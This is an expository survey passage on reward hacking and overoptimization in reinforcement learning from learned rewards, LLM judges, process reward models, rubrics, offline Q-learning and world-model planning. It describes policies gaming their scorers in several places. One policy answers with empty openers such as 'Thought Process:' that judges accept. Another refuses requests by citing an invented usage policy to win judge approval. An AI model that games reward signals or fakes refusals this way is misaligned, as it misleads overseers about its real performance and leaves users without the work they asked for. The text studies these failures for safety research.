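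The researchers also tried an entropy bonus, an extra reward for unpredictable output. They aimed for an entropy of 30 nats (the unit based on natural logarithms), equivalent to choosing evenly among about 10^13 texts. The policy then wrote several kinds of gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly", and its average score was again about 8.

Zhang and colleagues later needed an artificial conversion to get gibberish from a chat model, but here an ordinary policy produced it without one. This was easier because the continuations were only 24 tokens long and the classifier was a small network trained on product reviews rather than novels. The run shows that reinforcement learning can lead a policy away from fluent text, but it is weak evidence about how often this would happen with a strong reward model.

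### The penalized reward

To keep the text fluent, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the reward r(x, y) with

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives to answer y on prompt x, ρ(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy makes an answer 100 times as likely as the reference model does, the logarithm is 4.6, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.46 points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

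The researchers gave three reasons for the penalty. It encourages variety, as an entropy bonus does. It keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task, because annotators judged only whether a continuation was positive or descriptive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic.

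Runs with the same β sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, the researchers therefore chose a target for the KL divergence and let a simple controller adjust β:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error).

Suppose the target is 10 nats, as in the sentiment task with human annotators, and the policy has reached 15. The error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the policy stays at 15, β doubles after 35 adjustments.

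The penalty restored fluency, but the classifier was still not a good measure of what people wanted. In 77% of cases, annotators preferred continuations from a policy trained on 5,000 human comparisons to those from a policy trained against the classifier, although both runs used a penalty.

### Better summaries, then worse ones

Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 human labels for each task. They compared a reward model trained only on the original model's summaries with one they retrained 19 times on fresh labels as the policy changed. In their introduction, they report that annotators preferred the policy trained with fresh labels 71% of the time on Reddit posts. Their results table gives 64% for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles.

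Either figure suggests that fresh labels helped, but the evidence is noisy. In the same table, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time on Reddit posts, although more labels should not have made it worse. Fresh labels made almost no difference in the simpler style tasks. Collecting them also made it harder to catch careless annotators in time, so the researchers recommended collecting labels in large batches between training runs.

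Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, followed this advice and got much better summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the original posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. A learned reward can therefore be very useful when optimization is moderate.

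The researchers then optimized several policies against an earlier reward model, using a different value of β for each, and asked annotators to compare the results with human-written summaries. The summaries improved with light optimization but became worse with more, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, the model's scores were negatively correlated with the annotators' preferences.

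The published samples come from a policy that had moved 250 nats from the reference model, or about 5 nats per summary token. The summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Other summaries repeated the same misspellings, swear words and stock phrases, such as "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", and many ended with "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues noted that the summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post. The policy had combined real content with phrases that the reward model overrated.

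Optimizing a fixed formula can cause the same kind of decline as optimizing a learned reward. The researchers also used best-of-n sampling to optimize ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the rise and fall in quality in 2022. It used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. True quality followed d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling and d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are fitted constants. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula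 after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality started to fall at a greater distance. A KL penalty did not improve quality at any given distance and worked like stopping the training early, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) fits the same kind of curve to policies trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

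### The best policy under the penalty

The formula for the penalized reward explains why a weaker penalty can lead to such a sharp change. For a single prompt, training tries to maximize the average penalized reward:

sum over all answers y of π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / ρ(y))].

The solution takes four steps:

1. Define a candidate policy π*(y) = ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z. The constant Z is the sum of ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all answers, so the candidate's probabilities add up to 1.
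2. Take the logarithm of both sides and rearrange: r(y) = β log(π*(y) / ρ(y)) + β log Z.
3. Substitute this for r(y) in the average penalized reward. The terms with ρ cancel, which leaves β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).
4. The policy cannot change β log Z, and a KL divergence is never negative. It is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π*.

The best policy therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β). Suppose some gibberish is 10^−12 times as likely as good answers under the reference model but scores 10 points higher. Under the best policy, it is 10^−12 × e^(10/β) times as likely as good answers.

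| β | Gibberish relative to good answers | Share of gibberish in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^−8 | 0.000002% |
| 0.5 | 5 × 10^−4 | 0.05% |
| 0.4 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 300 | 99.7% |
| 0.2 | 5 × 10^9 | over 99.99% |

The penalty works almost perfectly at β = 0.5 but fails almost completely at β = 0.3. An overrated answer becomes as common as the good ones when its lead in score equals β × log(1/p), where p is its original probability relative to theirs. Here that happens at β ≈ 0.36. A safe value of β also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

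Long gibberish is much less likely than this. If a single 2,048-token string had a probability of 10^−6,144 and a 26-point lead, like that of Zhang and colleagues' best gibberish over GPT-5's answers, β would have to fall below about 0.002 before the string became common. But the probabilities of different strings add up, so a large family of overrated strings could together become common at a higher β.

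A real training run may also end before it reaches the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the highest possible reward at each KL divergence and found that their policies earned well below it after 2 million continuations, although longer training closed most of the gap. A policy can therefore look safe partly because training ended early.

### The reference model as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula for the best policy as a case of Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief using evidence. The reference model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence about which texts people want, and the best policy is the result of the update. Training with the penalty moves the policy toward that result.

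Without a KL penalty, the policy that earns the most reward always writes the single text with the highest score. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so a loss of variety does not prove that the reward is wrong. The sentiment experiment had both problems, because GPT-2 repeated one continuation and that continuation was nonsense.

The formula also explains why the entropy bonus solved only one of them. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a reference model that gives every string of tokens the same probability. A given string of gibberish is then as likely as a given sentence, so only the score can make the sentence more likely. The KL penalty works better because a real reference model has learned from human writing to give sentences a higher probability than gibberish.

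*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats penalized reinforcement learning as one of several methods for matching a target distribution. On this view, a model can produce a bad output either because the target favours it or because training missed the target. The KL penalty does not correct the reward model's scores, so if the reward model overrates an answer, the target overrates it too. Changing the method does not remove this error if the target stays the same. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that language models can exploit a reward model's adversarial examples.

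### When extreme errors are too common

The penalty can fail even when the policy hardly moves. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the learned reward as the sum of true quality and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that if the rewards of the reference model's answers are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the errors cause the heavy tail, such a policy may be no better than the reference model in true quality.

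To see why, suppose that the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that raises this share to 1% gains at least 10 points on average, at a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. A policy that instead scores above a million once in 100,000 answers also gains at least 10 points on average, but its divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the chance of a reward above t were e^(−t), which is not heavy-tailed, each of these changes would require about 10 nats.

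The proof shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They then used a gradient-based search to find text that the larger model scored highly. A policy that used the best text from this search in 1% of its answers would increase its average reward by less than 0.03 points, at a divergence of about 13 nats. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, but it gave no sign that the model was close to this failure.

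When errors are independent of true quality and not heavy-tailed, weakening the penalty keeps improving the answers, provided that quality has no upper limit. The independence assumption is doubtful. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from the average, but for the rest its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest rewards then go mostly to mediocre answers with large errors, so strong selection brings average quality back to where it started. They suggest that a link between error and quality also explains the decline reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, since the reward models they tested did not seem to have heavy-tailed errors.

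Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but it can create a different error if extreme outcomes matter. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a large one.

### Fluent errors

The KL penalty is weakest against bad answers that the reference model might easily have written. Under the rule for the best policy, gibberish with a probability of 10^−12 relative to good answers must score 27.6 × β points higher than them to become as common. A confident wrong answer that is one-tenth as likely as the correct one must score only 2.3 × β points higher. If the wrong answer scores 1 point higher, its share of the two answers' combined probability rises from 9% to 21% at β = 1, and to 94% at β = 0.2.

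The summaries by Ziegler and colleagues had a fluent flaw of this kind. Their policies copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Annotators preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. The researchers suspected that some annotators checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. Copying did make the summaries accurate, with no unsupported statements found in 55 of 60, but the researchers had wanted higher quality. The reward model may have predicted the annotators' choices well, in which case the problem was that the annotators favored copying. The penalty did little to discourage copying because copied sentences are fluent and the original GPT-2 already copied some of the time.

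A programming error at OpenAI produced a more extreme case. While Ziegler and colleagues were working on positive continuations, a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward but still kept the policy close to natural language. Their instructions told annotators to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested letting any annotator halt a training run, as a Toyota worker can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord.

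## Recent training runs against reward models and judges

Training runs from 2025 and 2026 use newer scoring methods than the early experiments did: process reward models, judge models that compare an answer with a reference solution, and judge models that check an answer against written criteria. In most of these runs, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score much more than it improved the answers. In a few, no exploit appeared even though the score had known flaws.

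Most of the runs use a training algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and the algorithm gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

The larger an answer's advantage, the more strongly training reinforces it. If one answer in a group of 16 scores 1 and the rest score 0, its advantage is 3.9. Its advantage is also 3.9 if it scores 0.51 and the rest score 0.50, so training can reinforce an answer as strongly for a small lead as for a large one.

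### Three tests of process reward models

*Reward Under Attack* tests open process reward models for mathematics: Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, in versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The Skywork models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so a solution's score is the score of its last step. The Qwen model is designed to find the first mistake, so a solution's score is the lowest score of any step.

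The first test applied fixed edits to solutions and measured how the scores of the two 7-billion-parameter models changed.

| Edit | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Changing the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding an unfounded assumption to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swapping in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |

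Both models correctly ignored rephrasing but often missed faults in the logic. The paper's text describes Skywork as stricter on swapped questions, but these averages don't fit that description, so it is unclear which model handles that edit better.

In the second test, the researchers used the gradient to choose up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The problems came from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The researchers optimized the tokens on eight solutions to 2024 problems, then added the same tokens to eight solutions to 2025 problems.

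| Model | 2024 solutions, before | With 100 tokens | 2025 solutions, before | With the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The attack worked very well on the smallest model, typically by inserting connecting words such as "Therefore" and formatting tokens. It barely changed the larger Skywork model's score. On the Qwen model, even the best insertion the search found lowered the score.

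In the third test, the researchers used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the 2024 problems, rewarded only by a process reward model. With the small Skywork model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

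A developer who had run only the gradient search would have judged the Qwen model the safest of the three. That search had to keep the flawed solution, whose worst step held the overall score down, but the policy could omit the solution altogether. A model that resists one kind of search may therefore still be vulnerable to another, even when the first uses the gradient and the second uses only scores.

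The Qwen model may have scored the sentence correctly by its own standard, since the sentence contains no mathematical error. The developers are then partly at fault for using the lowest step score as a reward for solving problems, because a text can get a perfect score without attempting an answer.

The Skywork policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out how much of its gain came from style, the researchers rephrased its solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the policy's average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems had hardly improved.

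The policy could solve almost none of the problems, so it had little chance to earn reward with correct solutions. A stronger policy might have behaved differently. The gradient search used only eight solutions, so its failure to find effective tokens on the Qwen model is weak evidence that none exist.

### A judge that accepted empty openings

A much larger judge failed in nearly the same way. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, saw the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and replied "yes" if it judged that the response matched the reference.

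During the run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, the trained policy wrote only "Thought Process:" 94.26% of the time, and most of its other responses were similar openings, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

The KL penalty in the run, with β = 0.01, was far too weak. Suppose the original policy would have given just "Thought Process:" as its whole response once in 10 billion times. The penalty for making that the usual response would be about 0.01 × log(10^10) ≈ 0.23 points, while a "yes" earned 1 point.

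Zhao and colleagues then tested ten responses that contained no answer, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution", on five sets of questions. The table gives the share that each judge marked correct, averaged over all responses and question sets, and the highest share for any one response on one set.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
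| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained for this task) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

A verifier that accepts few empty responses on average could still have a serious flaw, because a single response that works is enough for a policy to exploit. General-Verifier rejected most of the empty responses but accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of the AIME problems.

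The Qwen models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters resisted these responses better than those with 32 billion and 72 billion. The researchers suspect that large judges solve the problem and compare the reference with their own answer instead of the policy's. Consistent with this, removing the question from the judge's prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter model's average error rate on school arithmetic problems from 87.6% to zero. But on open-ended questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

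### Verifiers that policies did and did not exploit

Not every flawed judge leads to such a collapse. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems using several verifiers, which are programs or models that check an answer against a reference. A rule-based program checked each answer first. It almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 14% of correct ones on average, often because of their format. In some runs, a model therefore rechecked every answer the program rejected.

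The researchers found no exploitation when a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned as a verifier gave the second opinion. The policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when it was trained with the rule-based program alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the small model to verify answers more accurately. Among answers that the program had rejected, the model recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of its approvals were right, up from 68%. But the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned verifier, and its best average was 55.6%.

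The untrained verifier also had adversarial inputs. In separate tests, simple patterns such as empty characters and garbled text easily fooled all the verifiers that write out their reasoning, whether or not developers had fine-tuned them for the task. The policy trained against the untrained verifier did not exploit such patterns during its run. The rule-based program offered no protection, because the verifier could still approve any answer that the program rejected.

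Verifiers that directly output a verdict resisted the patterns much better, and a training run against one of them showed no exploitation. Huang and colleagues concluded that a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers does not predict how well it will resist exploitation when a model is trained against it.

### Rubrics and the length of training

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no reference answer, so developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

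In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three stronger judges.

| Task | Weak judge, start to end | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|
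| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

With the weak judge, a growing share of the apparent progress was false. With the strong judge, the share stayed roughly level, so the policy benefited from the judge's errors but did not come to rely on them more. For larger policies, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the share on medical questions again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

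The judges made ordinary errors, such as giving full credit when an answer met half of a criterion, reading in claims the answer had not made, or accepting something on roughly the right topic. The mix of errors hardly changed during training, which suggests that the policy mostly amplified systematic biases rather than discovering strange new inputs.

A better judge also cannot fix an incomplete rubric. After a policy was trained with the strong judge on medical questions, the three stronger judges preferred its answers to the original policy's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and the trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer and less accurate. The problem came from the written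 criteria, so the result does not support premise 1, which concerns errors in a learned score.

A flaw may show up only if a run lasts long enough. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy for 600 steps with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the policy's answers to separate questions. On medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600.

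A developer who stopped either run at step 200 would have seen real improvement and no decline. The training judge's score did not show the later decline. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so Yang and colleagues used it only for periodic checks.

### A refusal that also fooled stronger judges

Checks by a stronger judge can fail too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores as correct and used them to train smaller judges, some of which reasoned before giving a score. They then trained policies against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps, without a KL penalty, which they had found did not help.

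Policies trained against judges that did not reason showed the familiar pattern of a rising training score and a falling score from GPT-OSS-120B. Policies trained against reasoning judges earned high scores from both the training judge and GPT-OSS-120B, but the researchers read the answers and found that the scores were misleading. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse the request as a violation of a usage policy, make up that usage policy to fit the request, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate.

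The routine also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the policy won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models, including o4-mini. The training judges' prompt had even included a rule against answers designed to win high scores.

Of these runs, this one most clearly shows ordinary training reaching an adversarial input. The answers are fluent but useless to someone who asked for a story, and ordinary data would rarely contain a refusal based on an invented policy. The trained model found these answers without a gradient or an artificial conversion of its text.

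The reasoning judges learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, so they may have learned its weaknesses too. The same problem can affect other experiments that use a stronger judge to measure quality, because an exploit that fools both judges looks like progress. Huang and colleagues' runs are less exposed to it because their benchmarks have known correct answers.

### Biases that researchers planted

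In most experiments, when a run shows no exploit, the score may have no serious flaw or the policy may have failed to find one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these explanations by planting a known flaw. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer showed a chosen behaviour, such as praising itself, and tracked the judge's score without the bonus. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two tasks, with four planted biases each.

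The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The table orders the runs by when exploitation began. Its third column gives an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. The ratio is above 1 if the behaviour was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. For example, if 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be about 0.54.

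| Task | Behaviour that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Following instructions | A set format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
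| Following instructions | Blessing phrases | – | Not seen |
| Health questions | A set format | – | Not seen |

The policy found a behaviour sooner when it tended to accompany good answers, probably because training reinforced both. Wang and colleagues suggest that the last two behaviours were too rare in those tasks for the policy to find in time, and that longer training might have changed the result. Both flaws were deliberate, so these runs confirm that a policy can train against a flawed score without exploiting it.

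After the policy had discovered a behaviour, the behaviour spread faster if the policy could produce it easily. In five runs, the share of answers showing the behaviour rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The set format spread much more slowly. When the researchers asked the original model for each behaviour, it produced the format correctly 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

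The harm also varied. On a health benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The policy that learned self-praise scored 36.1, below the untrained model. The policy that learned to use certain words scored 44.4, so it kept only part of the gain from training.

### What puts an exploit within reach

A policy can reach an exploit more easily if its outputs before training are already close to it. Language models often begin a solution with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step", so the collapsed policies only had to learn to stop there. Zhao and colleagues' run sampled about 120,000 responses. If the original policy stopped after such a phrase once in 10,000 responses, the run would have produced about 12 examples to reinforce. If it did so once in a billion, the chance of sampling even one would have been about 0.01%. An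 ordinary policy is far less likely still to produce the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found.

Exploration also depends on the policy's other answers to the same prompt. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is an exploit that earns full marks. If the other seven are correct and also earn full marks, every advantage is zero and training doesn't reinforce the exploit. If the other seven are wrong and score zero, the exploit's advantage is 2.6. Training therefore reinforces exploits most on problems that the policy cannot solve. This may help explain why the AIME runs went so badly while one of Huang and colleagues' small verifiers guided a policy to real improvement.

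More training steps give a policy more chances to find a flaw and more time to amplify it. Exploitation of the planted biases began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, so a 200-step run would have missed three of the six exploits. A larger planted bonus led to earlier discovery, but it did not make the set format spread any faster afterwards.

Gradient access is less important than the attacks on image classifiers might suggest, since none of the policies in these training runs had it and most still found an exploit. It does help a search find unlikely combinations of tokens, such as the 100 that fooled the small Skywork model.

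A wide region of high scores should also be easier to find than a narrow one. *Reward Under Attack* measured width by changing the optimized tokens slightly and calculating the volume under the resulting surface of scores. For 100 tokens on the small Skywork model, the volume was 1.50, compared with 0.69 around random tokens. On the Qwen model it was 1.57, compared with 0.42, even though the optimized tokens had failed to raise the score. On this evidence, the volume does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

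The number of prompts an exploit works on may matter more in training. An exploit tied to one question is rewarded only when that question comes up, which happened once in Zhao and colleagues' run. A phrase that the judge accepts for most questions is rewarded in nearly every batch, and each update makes the policy more likely to use it on the other questions. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that generic rubric criteria such as "well-organized" recur across prompts, so a policy that finds an easy way to meet one can use it wherever that criterion appears.

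## Learned value functions and design scores outside language

Most language experiments measure true quality with another judge, which may share the weaknesses of the judge being optimized against. In simulated control, chemistry and protein design, researchers can instead compare a learned score with a simulator's result, a physics calculation or a laboratory measurement. They can then measure the size of the score's errors and how they grow as a search moves away from the training data.

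### How a value function overrates missing actions

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded behaviour, without letting it try anything new. Each record contains a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. A common method, Q-learning, fits a value function Q(s, a) by moving each estimate toward a target:

target = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′).

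The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how this goes wrong when the data lack some actions, a problem they called extrapolation error. Suppose a car's records include only braking in state s′:

1. The network also outputs an estimate for accelerating in s′. No record corrects this estimate, so it may be far too high or far too low.
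2. The maximum passes over estimates that are too low and picks one that is too high, as in the optimizer's curse.
3. Training moves Q(s, a) toward the inflated target, which spreads the error from a missing action to one that the data contain.
4. In later updates, states that lead to s get inflated targets too.

Unlike a frozen reward model's errors, which stay the same, a value function's errors enter the labels for its next update and can build up. If taking the maximum over actions adds 1 point of error each time and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the estimates end up 99 points too high, because 99 = 0.99 × (99 + 1). They can also grow without limit if raising the estimates for recorded actions raises those for actions missing from the data.

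Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents learned with the same algorithm from the same data, but only the first chose the actions that produced the data. The second did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent learned from a million steps of expert behaviour. It soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

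An agent that collects its own data can correct such errors, because it tries the actions it overrates and sees the results. Continued human feedback does the same for a reward model. For fixed data, Fujimoto and colleagues trained a second network to propose actions like those in the records and let the value function choose only among these. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing algorithms trained on fixed Atari data did worse than the policy that had collected it. The strongest algorithms had stable value estimates.

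### Conservative training

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed how the value function learns instead of restricting the policy's choices. They added a second term to the loss:

loss = ½ × (average squared gap between Q(s, a) and its target) + α × (average Q for actions the policy prefers − average Q for actions in the data).

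The new term lowers the estimates for actions that the policy prefers and raises them for actions in the data. If these are the same actions, the two effects cancel. The number α sets how strong the term is.

The main version replaces the first average with the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over all actions, which concentrates the downward push on the highest estimates. Suppose three actions have estimates of 5, 5 and 12, and only the first is in the data. The third action receives 99.8% of the downward push. Adversarial training is similar, but it needs the correct label for each input found. Conservative training instead relies on the assumption that a high estimate without data behind it is probably wrong.

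Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is on average no higher than its true value. The proof covers simpler models than the deep networks used in practice, and the estimates for individual actions can still be too high. The researchers also measured the gap between estimated and true value on three sets of Hopper data.

| Method | Medium-skill data | Mixed data | Medium-skill and expert data |
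|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate from 2 networks | +26 trillion | +15 million | +3.7 million |
| Lowest estimate from 20 networks | +885,000 | +2,470 | +24,050 |
| BEAR, which restricts the policy | +4.3 | +1,399 | +66 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −7.5 | −10.9 | −43.2 |

Taking the lowest of 20 estimates still left errors in the thousands or more, so all 20 networks must have overrated some of the same actions.

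In 2020, conservative Q-learning set several records on D4RL, a benchmark on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Its advantage was largest when the data mixed good and bad behaviour. On Hopper data from random and expert policies, it scored 110.5, compared with 11.1 for the best earlier method and 10.1 for imitating the data. With expert data alone it scored 109.9, hardly better than imitation at 109.0, and with random data alone it scored only 10.8. Conservative training can keep a policy from relying on bad estimates, but it can't make up for experience missing from the data.

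Newer methods are designed to be less pessimistic. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) builds its targets from several recorded steps, so the targets depend less on the network's own estimates. The method consistently beat single-step methods on D4RL. The 2020 term is still used, for example in *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025), which trains teams of agents on fixed data.

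### Plans that work only in the model

Some systems learn to predict how the world will change and then search for a good plan. The predictor is called a world model, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted result is closest to a goal. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested whether a longer search gives better plans. Their main planner worked as follows:

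1. Sample 300 sequences of actions.
2. Use the world model to predict each sequence's outcome, and keep the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, which is roughly their distance from the goal.
3. Sample 300 new sequences similar to those 30.
4. Repeat until there have been 30 rounds.

The researchers ran the current plan in a simulator after every round. On a task that required moving through a door between two rooms, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling while the true cost rose. After 30 rounds, the current plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

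Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, and two of those lost none.

On the door task, the world model's predicted cost distinguished failed plans from successful ones about as well as chance. Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced the losses on that task from 52% to 37%. It did not reduce them on a robot-arm task, where the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

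Tian and colleagues' remedy is to check whether a plan's actions match the states predicted for it. A small network estimates the total movement needed to get from one predicted state to the next, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions add up to something else. The penalty raised success on the door task after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%. Some of the world model's errors came from its training data, in which recorded positions did not match the images. A model fine-tuned on corrected positions reached 82%. The penalty is also a learned score, so a much longer search might find errors in it.

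*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theory of the problem that parallels Skalse and colleagues' theory of hackable rewards. It calls a world model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse, and proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Restricting the choice to a finite list of policies can make a reward unhackable, but the paper finds no similar guarantee for world models. It does derive a horizon within which a planner can avoid a weaker form of exploitation. Like the theorem about rewards, the main result shows that wrong rankings exist. Tian and colleagues' six sound combinations show that these rankings do not always mislead a planner.

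### Designs that fool their predictor

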